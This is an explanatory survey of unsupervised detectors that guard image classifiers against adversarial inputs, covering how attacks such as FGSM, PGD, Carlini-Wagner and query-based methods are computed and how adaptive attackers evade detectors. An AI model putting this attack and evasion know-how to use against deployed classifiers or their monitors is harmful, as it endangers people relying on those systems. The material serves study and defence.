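# Unsupervised assurance of deep networks against adversarial attacks, and how the defences compare

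## What is unsupervised assurance of a deep network?

Unsupervised assurance of a deep network means checking each answer the network gives in use with a monitor built from normal data alone. It is a response to adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately makes a small change to an input so that the network gives a wrong answer. The monitor, or detector, compares each input, or the network's internal response to it, with normal inputs or responses, and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. Most work on these detectors concerns networks that classify images, and the basic terms come from that work.

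### Classifiers, layers and features

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A deep network computes this function in stages, the layers. In the simple networks that Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, take as their model, layer *i* multiplies the numbers from the layer before it by a matrix of weights A, adds a vector of constants b, and replaces every negative result with zero (an operation with the name ReLU):

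hᵢ = ReLU(Aᵢ · hᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

For each input, a hidden layer produces numbers hᵢ, called latent features or activations. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and later layers to whatever helps tell the classes apart.

The last layer produces one number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive values that add up to 1, by dividing exp(z) for each logit z by the sum of exp(z) over all classes. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier gives logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "stop", "yield" and "speed limit". Softmax turns them into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier answers "stop". The 0.67 is not necessarily the chance that this answer is right, because the values for the known classes always add up to 1, even when the input resembles nothing in the training data. This is one reason to want a separate check.

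Training adjusts the weights until the average error on a large set of labelled examples is small. After that the weights stay fixed, and the network processes each new input in a single pass through its layers.

Four image sets recur in the experiments:

- MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits.
- SVHN holds about 99,000 colour images of digits from house numbers, cropped from street photographs.
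- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels on a side, of ten kinds of object such as trucks, frogs and ships.
- ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs in a thousand or more classes; Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version with 200 classes.

The datasets used to test detectors differ a good deal in difficulty, and MNIST is the easiest of the four discussed here. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on each dataset for their comparison of detectors, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*. The classifiers reached 98.7% accuracy on MNIST, 95.0% on SVHN, 89.1% on CIFAR-10 and 65% on Tiny ImageNet.

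### Adversarial inputs and the size of a change

A self-driving car needs a classifier for traffic signs. *Safe Machine Learning and Defeating Adversarial Attacks*, a 2018 magazine article by Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, shows two pictures of a stop sign that look alike. The classifier labels the first correctly but labels the second "yield", because an attacker has added a faint, carefully computed pattern to it.

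The article sets three conditions for an adversarial input. The network must classify the original correctly, it must misclassify the altered version, and a person must not be able to notice the alteration. The first condition excludes ordinary errors, such as misreading a dirty sign that no attacker has altered. The network under attack is called the victim model. The attacker does not change its weights, which distinguishes this kind of attack, known as evasion, from poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself.

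An algorithm can't include a human viewer, so researchers replace the third condition with a limit on the distance between the original and altered inputs, called the perturbation budget. Three ways of measuring this distance are common. For example, suppose an image has three pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attacker changes them to 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. The changes are 0, +0.3 and −0.4.

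| Distance | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many pixels changed | 2 |
| L2 | ordinary straight-line distance | √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 |
| L-infinity | the largest change to any one pixel | 0.4 |

The choice of distance matters because each one permits different changes to the input. On a 784-pixel MNIST image, an L-infinity budget of 0.1 lets the attacker shift every pixel by a tenth of the brightness range, which gives an L2 distance of 2.8. An L2 budget of 2.8 would also let the attacker turn seven black pixels fully white, which anyone would see. None of the distances matches human perception, and a result for one budget is weak evidence about another.

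### What "assurance" meant in 2018

The phrase "unsupervised model assurance" appears in *Assured Deep Learning* (2018), a conference paper by Rouhani and co-authors. The paper aims to "reliably quantify the confidence of the prediction in a neural network", so that people can use networks in drones and unmanned vehicles. Its method examines a network's learned features before an attack has succeeded. Rouhani's doctoral thesis, *Succinct and Assured Machine Learning* (2018), likewise calls on developers to secure reliability early in development.

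In practice, unsupervised assurance adds one output alongside the network's ordinary answer. The magazine article by Rouhani and colleagues describes this output as a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system treats the input as adversarial, which in effect lets the classifier answer "don't know" when it previously could not. The score comes from Modular Robust Redundancy, a set of extra modules, called defenders, that examine the input in parallel with the victim model.

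This is a modest sense of "assurance", because a detector's threshold gives only statistical assurance, which is no more reliable than the tests behind it. It lacks the kind of proof offered by certified defences, a separate line of research. These prove, for particular inputs, that no change below a stated size can alter the network's answer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts them among the most promising directions.

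### The work before deployment and the check afterwards

*DeepFense* (Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, 2017) describes building a detector once, in an offline phase, and then running it on every input in an online phase.

Offline, the engineers first fit a description of normal behaviour to clean (unmanipulated) inputs. The description might be the typical position of the latent features for each class. They then measure how far clean inputs usually stray from it and set a threshold. If 99% of clean "stop" signs lie within a certain distance of the centre of their class, that distance can be the threshold, and about 1 in 100 clean stop signs should then set off a false alarm. Finally, they test the detector on data that wasn't used in the fitting, because the false alarm rate on new data can be higher than intended. A single DeepFense defender flagged 2.9% of clean MNIST test images with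 its threshold at the 1% setting, and 6.9% at the 5% setting.

Online, the victim model classifies the input, the detector computes the distance from the centre of the predicted class, and the system compares this distance with the stored threshold. Nothing is learned at this stage, but an operator can still make the check stricter or looser by moving the threshold. *CuRTAIL*, an earlier account of the same approach by Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, presents this as an advantage over defences that must be retrained for every change in the level of security.

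### Detecting an attack or classifying through it

Another defence against the altered stop sign is to train a network that still classifies it as "stop". The leading method of this kind, adversarial training, generates adversarial inputs during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. A detector only has to determine that the label "yield" cannot be trusted, without identifying the sign.

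Detection became popular partly because classifying adversarial inputs correctly had proved harder. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2017 that no defence had yet managed it, and that researchers had therefore turned to detecting and rejecting such inputs. Detection also appealed because a detector can leave the victim model unchanged, whereas adversarial training takes a lot of computation and, as NIST notes, usually lowers accuracy on clean data.

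Detection leaves the victim model's accuracy unchanged, but the whole system now refuses some clean inputs and gives no answer for them. A photo archive can pass a refused input to a person, while a car approaching a junction has to act at once. Detection also takes computation, and in Modular Robust Redundancy each defender on a hidden layer needs about as much as the victim model. Aldahdooh and colleagues point out that a detector can also be useful alongside a robust classifier, for instance to find out whether an attack explains a disagreement between that classifier and the original one.

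### Supervised and unsupervised detectors

An unsupervised detector, as Aldahdooh and colleagues define it, uses only clean training data in its design and training. The most direct way to build a detector is supervised, which means training a second classifier to tell inputs produced by known attacks from clean ones.

Here, "unsupervised" means that a detector is trained without examples of attacks. In machine learning generally, the word means learning from data without labels. An unsupervised detector may still use the labels of its clean images, and the DeepFense defenders do, since they learn a separate centre for each class.

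The argument for this restriction is that nobody knows what the next attack will be. A supervised detector learns the traces left by particular attacks, and *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) observes that its performance depends strongly on which attacks supplied the training data. Clean data do not change when somebody invents a new attack. If a detector has learned the distribution of normal stop signs, it can in principle flag any input outside that distribution, whatever method produced the input.

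The argument holds only if adversarial inputs look abnormal by the measure the detector uses. The detector will miss an attack whose latent features resemble those of a normal "yield" sign, and it may flag a stop sign half covered in snow even though nobody has tampered with it. Because it learns from clean data, the detector doesn't need to assume which attack will come, but it does assume that all attacks look abnormal in this way.

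Detectors also score lower without supervision. *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022) compared the same detectors in both settings by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, which looks at how the distances from an input to its neighbours are distributed, scored 0.835 with supervision and 0.776 without. The gap was much smaller for the paper's own method, which analyses the structure of the network's activations and scored 0.884 with supervision and 0.873 without. The paper warns that the supervised figures can give a false sense of security, since a defender in the field cannot anticipate the attacker's algorithm. The unsupervised figures are probably a better forecast of how a detector will perform there.

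### Degrees of supervision

The two kinds are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, because developers can train a detector without adversarial inputs and still use such inputs to set a threshold or to weight several scores.

DeepFense, for example, trains its defenders on clean data only, and Rouhani and colleagues call the method unsupervised, but it uses adversarial inputs to decide how much each defender's alarm counts. The researchers create these inputs with several attacks and record how each defender responds. A defender that flags M₁ adversarial and M₀ clean inputs receives the weight P = M₁ / (M₁ + M₀). For a new input, the system multiplies together the values 1 − P of all the defenders that raise an alarm, subtracts the product from 1, and issues a warning if the result is at least 0.5. A defender with a weight of 0.6 can therefore trigger the warning alone, while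 it takes two defenders with a weight of 0.4, which together give 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64.

A well-known detector by Lee and co-authors describes the clean features of each class with a Gaussian distribution. It measures how far a new input lies from that distribution at every layer (the Mahalanobis distance), then combines the layers' distances with a regression trained on clean and adversarial data. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) classifies this detector as supervised. It relies on attacks more heavily than DeepFense does, since a regression fits all its weights jointly, but both designs use clean data to describe normal inputs and attacks to help combine several measurements into one decision.

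*Unsupervised Adversarial Detection without Extra Model* (2023) applies the label most loosely. The method uses an attack while training the network itself, but the paper calls it unsupervised because the network does not learn the attacks directly, the training attack is weak, and the tests use other types of attack. Those are fair reasons to expect the method to carry over to other attacks. However, it does not learn from clean data alone, so it would count as supervised by the definition of Aldahdooh and colleagues.

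Every detector has to be tested on adversarial inputs, and this does not make it supervised as long as nobody uses the results to adjust it. Knowing at which step the developers first used an attack therefore helps to show whether a detector described as unsupervised really is.

### Two error rates and three attackers

Two numbers describe a detector at a given threshold. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. If a detector flags 150 of 200 adversarial images and 30 of 1,000 clean ones, its detection rate is 75% and its false positive rate is 3%. A stricter threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only successful attacks in the detection rate. An altered image that the victim model still classifies correctly has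 done no harm, and including it would make the detection rate harder to interpret.

Both numbers also depend on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels:

- With zero knowledge, the attacker knows the victim model but is unaware that a detector is in place.
- With perfect knowledge, the attacker also knows the detector and its parameters, and designs an input to mislead both at once.
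- With limited knowledge, the attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how its makers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. The usual course is then to train a substitute on similar data, defeat that, and hope that the same inputs work on the original.

An attacker with perfect knowledge is also called an adaptive attacker. A detector that fails against an unaware attacker will fail against the other two, and one that withstands an adaptive attacker should withstand a less informed one. Few real attackers will know everything, but NIST explains that assuming they do tests a system against the worst case. Recent work on detectors follows this approach. For example, *GraphRectify* (2026) ends its evaluation with attacks on the classifier and the detector together.

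The older terms "white-box" and "black-box" are ambiguous here because they can refer to knowledge of the victim model or of the detector. An attacker might have every weight of the victim model but not know that the detector exists. The comparison by Aldahdooh and colleagues classifies this as a white-box attack because the attacker has access to the victim model. DeepFense classifies it as black-box because the attacker is unaware of the defence. A high score "against white-box attacks" may therefore mean that a detector caught attacks designed to evade it, or only that it caught attacks made without trying to evade it.

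## How are adversarial inputs made?

Most attacks use the same mathematics as training. A training algorithm uses a loss function J to measure the network's error on an example, computes the gradient to find how each weight affects the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to increase the loss. For classifiers, J is usually the cross-entropy, −log p(y | x), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label y. If that probability drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises from 0.11 to 2.3.

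*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines the attacker's task as finding the change δ, within the perturbation budget, that makes J(x + δ, y) largest. Solving this exactly is impractical for a large network, so attacks approximate the solution. Some attacks instead look for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. These choices affect the signals available to a detector, even when, as here, the attacker is unaware of the detector.

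### One step along the gradient

A linear score, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, shows why tiny changes can matter so much. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε raises the score most by adding ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every pixel with a negative weight. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that, with n pixels and weights of average size m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

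An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If each pixel has a weight of size 0.01 and the attacker changes each by 0.1, choosing the signs so that every change moves the score in the same direction, the score shifts by 784 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.784. If the attacker chose the signs at random, each pixel would add or subtract 0.001 and most of the changes would cancel, leaving a typical total of 0.001 × √784, or about 0.028. Choosing the signs well therefore makes changes of the same size 28 times as effective. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixel values, so it would be almost 390 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has three values per pixel.

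The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this idea to a deep network, with the gradient in place of the weights:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, so a single gradient computation is enough. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A network trained on images with a random ±ε added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM inputs, so random noise was a poor substitute for adversarial changes even in training.

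The paper concludes that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. A ReLU network is linear within small regions and bends where they meet. In its experiments, there were more bends along the FGSM direction than along random ones, and the clean image and its FGSM version lay in different linear regions. So the calculation with 784 pixels explains how small changes to many pixels can add up, but it poorly describes what a deep network computes between the two images.

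FGSM leaves a conspicuous trace because it changes nearly every pixel by the full ε, whether or not that much is needed. This gives detectors of unnatural noise a strong signal, but detectors that rely on low model confidence may miss it. The attack is also weak for the amount it changes an image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested it on 50,000 ImageNet photographs in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. Accuracy fell by half at the smallest ε, then stayed roughly level until ε reached 32 brightness levels out of 255. It approached zero only near 128, where people could no longer recognise the pictures either. Catching FGSM inputs is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch subtler attacks.

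### Many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues improved the attack by repeating it with a small step size α and recomputing the gradient each time. This is the basic iterative method (BIM):

x₀ = x,  xᵢ₊₁ = Clip(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xᵢ, y)))

The Clip function returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the edge of the allowed range. In the experiments, each step changed a pixel by one brightness level, and the attack took 20 steps when ε was 16 levels. A variant moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so that the network labels a dog as an aeroplane rather than as another breed of dog.

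Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but starts from a random point within the budget, and is often repeated from several such points. Despite its name, it performs gradient ascent on the loss. After each step it projects the image back to the nearest allowed point, which for an L-infinity budget is the same as clipping. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at points far apart, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They therefore conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD, which they call a "universal" first-order adversary. They concede that isolated points with much higher loss may exist where gradient methods cannot easily find them.

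A later version, MI-FGSM, adds momentum, so each step also follows the directions of earlier steps. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), this steadies the path and makes the attack more effective.

Iteration makes attacks much stronger. With each pixel's change limited to 8 brightness levels, the single-step attack FGSM cut the accuracy of Aldahdooh and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier from 89.1% to 14.5%, while the iterative attacks BIM and PGD cut it to 1.9% and 0.8%.

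Iterated changes are also finer, which makes them fragile. Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial images with a budget of 16 levels, printed them, and photographed the prints with a phone. They then counted how many of the images that had fooled the network it now classified correctly. They tested randomly chosen images and images on which the network was at least 80% confident both before and after the attack.

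| Attack | Undone by the photo, random images | Undone by the photo, confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| BIM | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| BIM towards the least likely class | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Each experiment used only about 100 images, but the differences are large enough to be meaningful. The paper suggests that iterative attacks reach high confidence by adjusting pixel values to one another so precisely that printing and photographing the image ruins the effect. Blur, noise and JPEG compression also undid up to 80–90% of the iterative attacks. A detector can therefore test whether an image's label changes after a mild blur, since a clean photograph should usually keep its label. Confidence is a less dependable clue because PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so the network can assign the wrong label with high confidence.

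### A few pixels, changed a lot

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) limits the number of altered pixels, the L0 distance. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, compute the derivative of every output Fⱼ with respect to every pixel xᵢ, a table known as the Jacobian. For a chosen wrong class t, they look for pixels that raise the output for t and lower the others. The saliency of pixel i is

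S(i) = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|

provided that the first factor is positive and the sum is negative; otherwise it is zero. A pixel that raises the target at a rate of 0.3 and lowers the rest at a combined rate of 0.2 scores 0.06. One that raises the target at 0.5 but raises the others as well scores nothing.

*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) explains that few single pixels meet both conditions, so in practice the attack searches over pairs. It sets the best pair to full or zero brightness and repeats until the network classifies the image as t. On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues got the network to classify a digit as the chosen class in 97% of attempts, altering 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

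How large this change is depends on the measure. If all 32 pixels change by the full brightness range, the average change over the image is 0.04 per pixel, less than half that of an FGSM attack with ε = 0.1. The L2 distance, however, is √32 = 5.7, twice the 2.8 of the FGSM attack. A detector that averages over the whole image may therefore overlook JSMA, while one that looks for isolated extreme pixels has a good chance of detecting it. Aldahdooh and colleagues warn in particular about detectors that rely on removing noise, because the filter may leave the few altered pixels as they are.

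### The nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-authors designed *DeepFool* (2015) to find a change that is only just large enough. For a linear classifier with two classes, where the sign of f(x) = w · x + b decides the label, the closest point with a different label lies straight across the boundary f = 0. The shortest change that reaches it is

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

In the example with 784 weights of size 0.01, ‖w‖² is 0.0784. If the clean image has a score of 0.3, DeepFool brings it to the boundary by changing each pixel by 0.038. FGSM with ε = 0.1 would move the score well past the boundary, to −0.484. Both attacks change the image in the same direction here because all the weights are equally large. With unequal weights, DeepFool would change the pixels with larger weights more.

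DeepFool handles a deep network's curved boundaries and multiple classes by replacing the network with a linear approximation at the current image, stepping to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeating the process from there. It stops as soon as the label changes (*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). It then multiplies the total perturbation by slightly more than 1 to make sure the image is across the boundary. The perturbation is usually small, but it need not be the smallest possible because each step relies on an approximation.

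DeepFool makes a faint change spread over many pixels and leaves the image barely inside the wrong class, which is nearly the opposite of FGSM's trace. The noise may be too small for a detector to measure. But the two leading classes are almost tied, so the network's confidence tends to be low and a slight disturbance can reverse its answer. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) build a detector partly on this instability. They argue that adversarial inputs tend to lie near decision boundaries, where small random noise disturbs the network's features more than it does for clean inputs. This argument fits DeepFool well, but it is a poorer fit for attacks that continue beyond the boundary.

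### Choosing the confidence

The Carlini-Wagner attack lets the attacker decide how far beyond the boundary to go. It developed from the first attack on deep networks, by Szegedy and co-authors, which balanced the size of the change against the loss for a chosen label. Carlini and Wagner replaced the loss with a function of the logits Z and minimise

‖δ‖ + c · g(x′),  g(x′) = max(highest rival logit − Zₜ(x′), −k)

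where t is the wrong class the attacker wants, c sets the balance between the two terms, and k is the confidence setting. Each pixel takes the form ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, so that an ordinary optimiser can vary w freely without producing an invalid image. There are versions for the L0, L2 and L-infinity distances.

Suppose the traffic-sign classifier gives logits of 2 for "stop", 1 for "yield" and 0 for "speed limit", and an attacker wants "yield". At the start, g = 2 − 1 = 1. As the attack raises "yield" and lowers "stop", g falls, reaching 0 when the two are equal. With k = 0, g stops falling there, and the attack then works only on shrinking the change to the input. With k = 10, g keeps falling until "yield" leads its nearest rival by 10, where softmax gives "yield" about 22,000 times the rival's probability.

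Carlini-Wagner attacks leave quite different traces depending on the confidence parameter k. At k = 0 the input resembles DeepFool's, with a minimal change and a score for the wrong class only slightly above the next highest. At a high k the change is larger and the network classifies the input wrongly with high confidence, which defeats a detector that looks for low confidence. Aldahdooh and colleagues list the high-confidence setting as a separate attack, used to fool detectors. A report that a detector catches Carlini-Wagner inputs means little without the value of k.

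### Attacks without gradients

The attacks described so far all need the victim model's weights, or at least its gradients. An attacker without them can craft inputs on a substitute network instead, because an input that misleads one network often misleads another. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) describes how to build the substitute using only the labels the victim returns. The attacker submits some inputs, trains a network on the returned labels, uses that network's Jacobian to pick new inputs in informative directions, and submits those too. After several rounds, the attacker runs an ordinary gradient attack on the substitute.

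Adversarial inputs are less effective on a network other than the one they were made on. Goodfellow and colleagues found that FGSM inputs made on one network caused errors on a second in 40.9% of cases, compared with 89.4% for inputs made directly on a network of the second kind. Transfer can still work after the images are printed, and Kurakin and colleagues misled a phone app with printed images that they had computed on a different model.

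A transferred input has the same kind of pixel pattern as a direct attack, but the victim's hidden layers may respond to it differently because the attacker optimised it for another network's layers. A detector that reads the victim's layers can therefore perform very differently on transferred and direct attacks. In tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues, a supervised detector based on density and uncertainty flagged 84% of CIFAR-10 inputs computed with BIM on the victim model, but 3% of those computed on a substitute.

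Query-based attacks work on the victim model itself and learn from its answers. The simplest approach estimates the gradient by raising and lowering one pixel by a small amount h and comparing the outputs:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ changes only pixel i. Estimating one gradient over every pixel of an MNIST image takes 1,568 queries. Square Attack doesn't use gradients. It places coloured squares at random positions, within the budget, and keeps those that reduce the correct class's lead over its closest rival. The resulting perturbation is a patchwork of blocks, often at the limit of the budget, without the fine pattern that PGD produces.

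Square Attack needs the output probabilities, whereas HopSkipJump needs only the label. HopSkipJump starts with an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the clean original until it is just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. It then makes small random changes, estimates the direction of the boundary from which ones flip the label, and repeats the process closer to the original. Like DeepFool's, the resulting inputs should have faint perturbations and be classified with low confidence. However, Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute one detector's poor results on MNIST to HopSkipJump inputs with confidence as high as that of clean images, so the geometry of an attack is only a rough guide to the inputs a given detector will receive.

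*Adversarial Attacks and Defences* notes that sending a large number of queries also makes an attacker easier to notice, though only for a defence that tracks requests over time rather than judging each input separately.

An attacker can also rotate and shift an image without adding noise, trying different angles and shifts and keeping the combination with the highest loss. With rotation settings of 30 on CIFAR-10 and 60 on SVHN, Aldahdooh and colleagues reduced accuracy to 52.6% and 17.0%. These attacks change almost every pixel, often by a lot, so the usual perturbation budgets do not apply, and a person would easily notice a strong tilt. But the picture contains nothing artificial, so a detector of added noise has nothing to find. Flagging every tilted sign would also flag photographs from a badly mounted camera.

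### AutoAttack and the attacks in current tests

An evaluator who chooses and tunes an attack by hand can easily end up with a weak one. AutoAttack reduces this risk by using a fixed set of four attacks, three based on gradients and one, Square Attack, based on queries. Two of the gradient attacks are forms of Auto-PGD, which adds momentum to PGD, adjusts the step size as it runs and restarts from the best point found so far. The third, FAB, searches for a minimal change that makes the network misclassify the image. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The standard form of AutoAttack tests the classifier and does not try to evade a detector.

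PGD remains the common reference point for evaluating defences, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack. Recent tests of detectors also use AutoAttack and Carlini-Wagner. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) use all three, along with MI-FGSM and a "flow" attack that bends the image smoothly instead of adding noise. They test on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10, another collection of everyday objects.

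The target models are CLIP-style vision-language models, which turn an image and a phrase into lists of numbers and measure how well the two match. To classify an image, the model compares it with one phrase per class, such as "a photo of a ship", and chooses the best match. The match scores serve as logits and have gradients with respect to the pixels, so the older attacks work without modification.

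The same tests show how much the trace attacks leave in a model's confidence varies. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tried a simple detector that uses only the highest class probability. With one of the models on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.90 against PGD but 0.70 against Carlini-Wagner with k = 10. On Tiny ImageNet its AUC exceeded 0.99 against both attacks, and on STL-10 it was 0.67 and 0.63. An attack's name is therefore not enough to predict whether confidence will reveal it.

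Attacks with the same name can also have different settings. The paper ran the standard AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, but used a simpler 20-step iterative attack as a fallback on Tiny ImageNet. Its PGD budget was 0.04, about 10 brightness levels, on two of the image sets and 0.03 on STL-10. Zhou and colleagues used budgets from 8 levels down to 1, a harder test for any detector that depends on the size of the change. In 2021, Aldahdooh and colleagues included JSMA, DeepFool and rotation, but none of the five attacks on the vision-language models is limited to changing a few pixels, so high scores there are little evidence about sparse changes.

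## Do adversarial inputs lie where training data are sparse?

Attacks leave such different traces that a detector designed for one attack will miss others. Many unsupervised detectors therefore look for a property that all adversarial inputs might share. Their designers assume that training data cover only a small part of the input space, and that attacks push inputs into the rest.

Rouhani and colleagues propose sparse training data as the root cause of adversarial inputs. Labelled data are scarce, they argue, and the space has too many dimensions for any realistic dataset to fill. As a two-dimensional example, suppose one class lies at x₁ = 1 and another at x₁ = −1, while x₂ is irrelevant and stays within 0.1 of zero in the training data. The boundary x₁ = 0 separates the classes, but so does x₁ + 8x₂ = 0, and the training data give no reason to prefer the first. With the second boundary,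 an attacker can change the label of the point (1, 0) by lowering x₂ by 0.13, which drops the score from 1 to −0.04. The altered point lies just outside the range of the training data, so a monitor that had learned this range could flag it.

Other researchers explain the same idea using a manifold, a thin curved surface within the space of all pixel combinations. In their account, natural images lie on or near this surface, and attacks move them off it. *NAPPure* (2025) describes this idea as the usual starting point for defences that clean an image before classifying it, and *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists it among several competing explanations.

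Three claims are easily confused here. The weakest is that known attacks usually produce inputs in sparse regions. A much stronger claim is that every adversarial input must lie in a sparse region, even if the attacker tries to avoid such regions. The third, which a detector also depends on, is that a density learned from clean data can distinguish sparse regions from well-covered ones.

### Where known attacks land

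In the second-to-last layer of a four-layer MNIST classifier, Rouhani and colleagues measured how far each image's latent features lay from the centre of its predicted class. Adversarial images made with FGSM tended to lie farther out than clean ones, but the researchers warn that a threshold on this raw distance would raise many false alarms. Clean and adversarial images separated well only in a defender, a copy of the network retrained to keep the classes apart.

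This test is favourable because it uses MNIST and FGSM, whose perturbations are conspicuous. It supports the weakest claim for FGSM, but provides little evidence about attacks with fainter perturbations.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, start from a different argument. A person still sees the original object in an adversarial image, so the change has no meaning, and they infer that it must push the image off the manifold. To measure this, they score an input by its closeness to training images of the predicted class, using the features φ of the last hidden layer:

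K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

The sum runs over the training images xᵢ of that class, and σ sets how quickly an image's contribution falls with distance. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 0.5 adds 0.78 to the score and one at distance 3 adds 0.0001. An input far from all of these images therefore scores close to zero.

Feinman and colleagues tracked a few MNIST images through a BIM attack. The density under the correct class fell, the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the step where the predicted label changed. This fits the idea that attacks leave the region of the original class. But the detector scores an input by its density under the predicted class, which keeps rising after the label changes. The method therefore works only if the attack stops before that density reaches values that are normal for the wrong class.

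The researchers acknowledge that density may fail when an adversarial input lies very near the wrong class's region. To cover some of these cases, they also measure uncertainty by switching off random units in the network and seeing how much its outputs vary. Density and uncertainty together reached an AUC of 0.926 on MNIST, a figure that does not separate their contributions.

Carlini and Wagner found that on CIFAR-10 the same density score was higher for adversarial inputs than for their clean originals 80% of the time. Yet *PixelDefend* (2017) reports clear differences between clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images under a density model of the pixels. So whether an adversarial input lies in a sparse region depends partly on the space in which one measures density.

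These direct measurements are old. More recent evidence is indirect, but it does fit the picture of a largely unexplored space. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined how much of the input space a network confidently assigns to each class. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9, and repeated this many times. They then estimated the number of directions in which the resulting images vary, using the participation ratio

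(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one direction. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

The ratio, a measure of dimension, was about 10 for the natural images of a CIFAR-10 class and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to that class. A CLIP model gave a similar result on larger images, even when the "class" was a string of random letters. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher when the set of images confidently assigned to a class had a lower dimension.

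Networks therefore give confident labels across a vast region that contains no training images. Far more directions lead away from the set of natural images than along it, so an attacker who follows the gradient will probably leave that set. The experiment does not settle whether adversarial inputs lie where training data are sparse, because its samples start from noise, whereas an attack on a photograph starts among the natural images and may move only a short way.

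### Errors among typical inputs

Testing whether adversarial inputs *must* lie where data are sparse requires the true density of the data, which nobody knows for photographs. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018; also known as *Adversarial Spheres*) avoids this problem by using artificial data. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier has to determine which. The points are spread evenly over each sphere, so no part of a sphere is sparser than another.

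A ReLU network trained on 50 million such points made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then ran PGD, returning the point to its sphere after every step. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points lay 1.25 apart. These adversarial inputs have exactly the same density as clean ones, so even a detector using the exact density could not separate them on that basis.

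The paper also proves a limit on how far away the errors can be. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With μ = 1% and n = 500, this gives 2.33 / 22.4, or 0.10. Reducing the errors to one in 10 million raises the limit only to 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that on such data there is "no hope of finding some identifying characteristic" of adversarial inputs.

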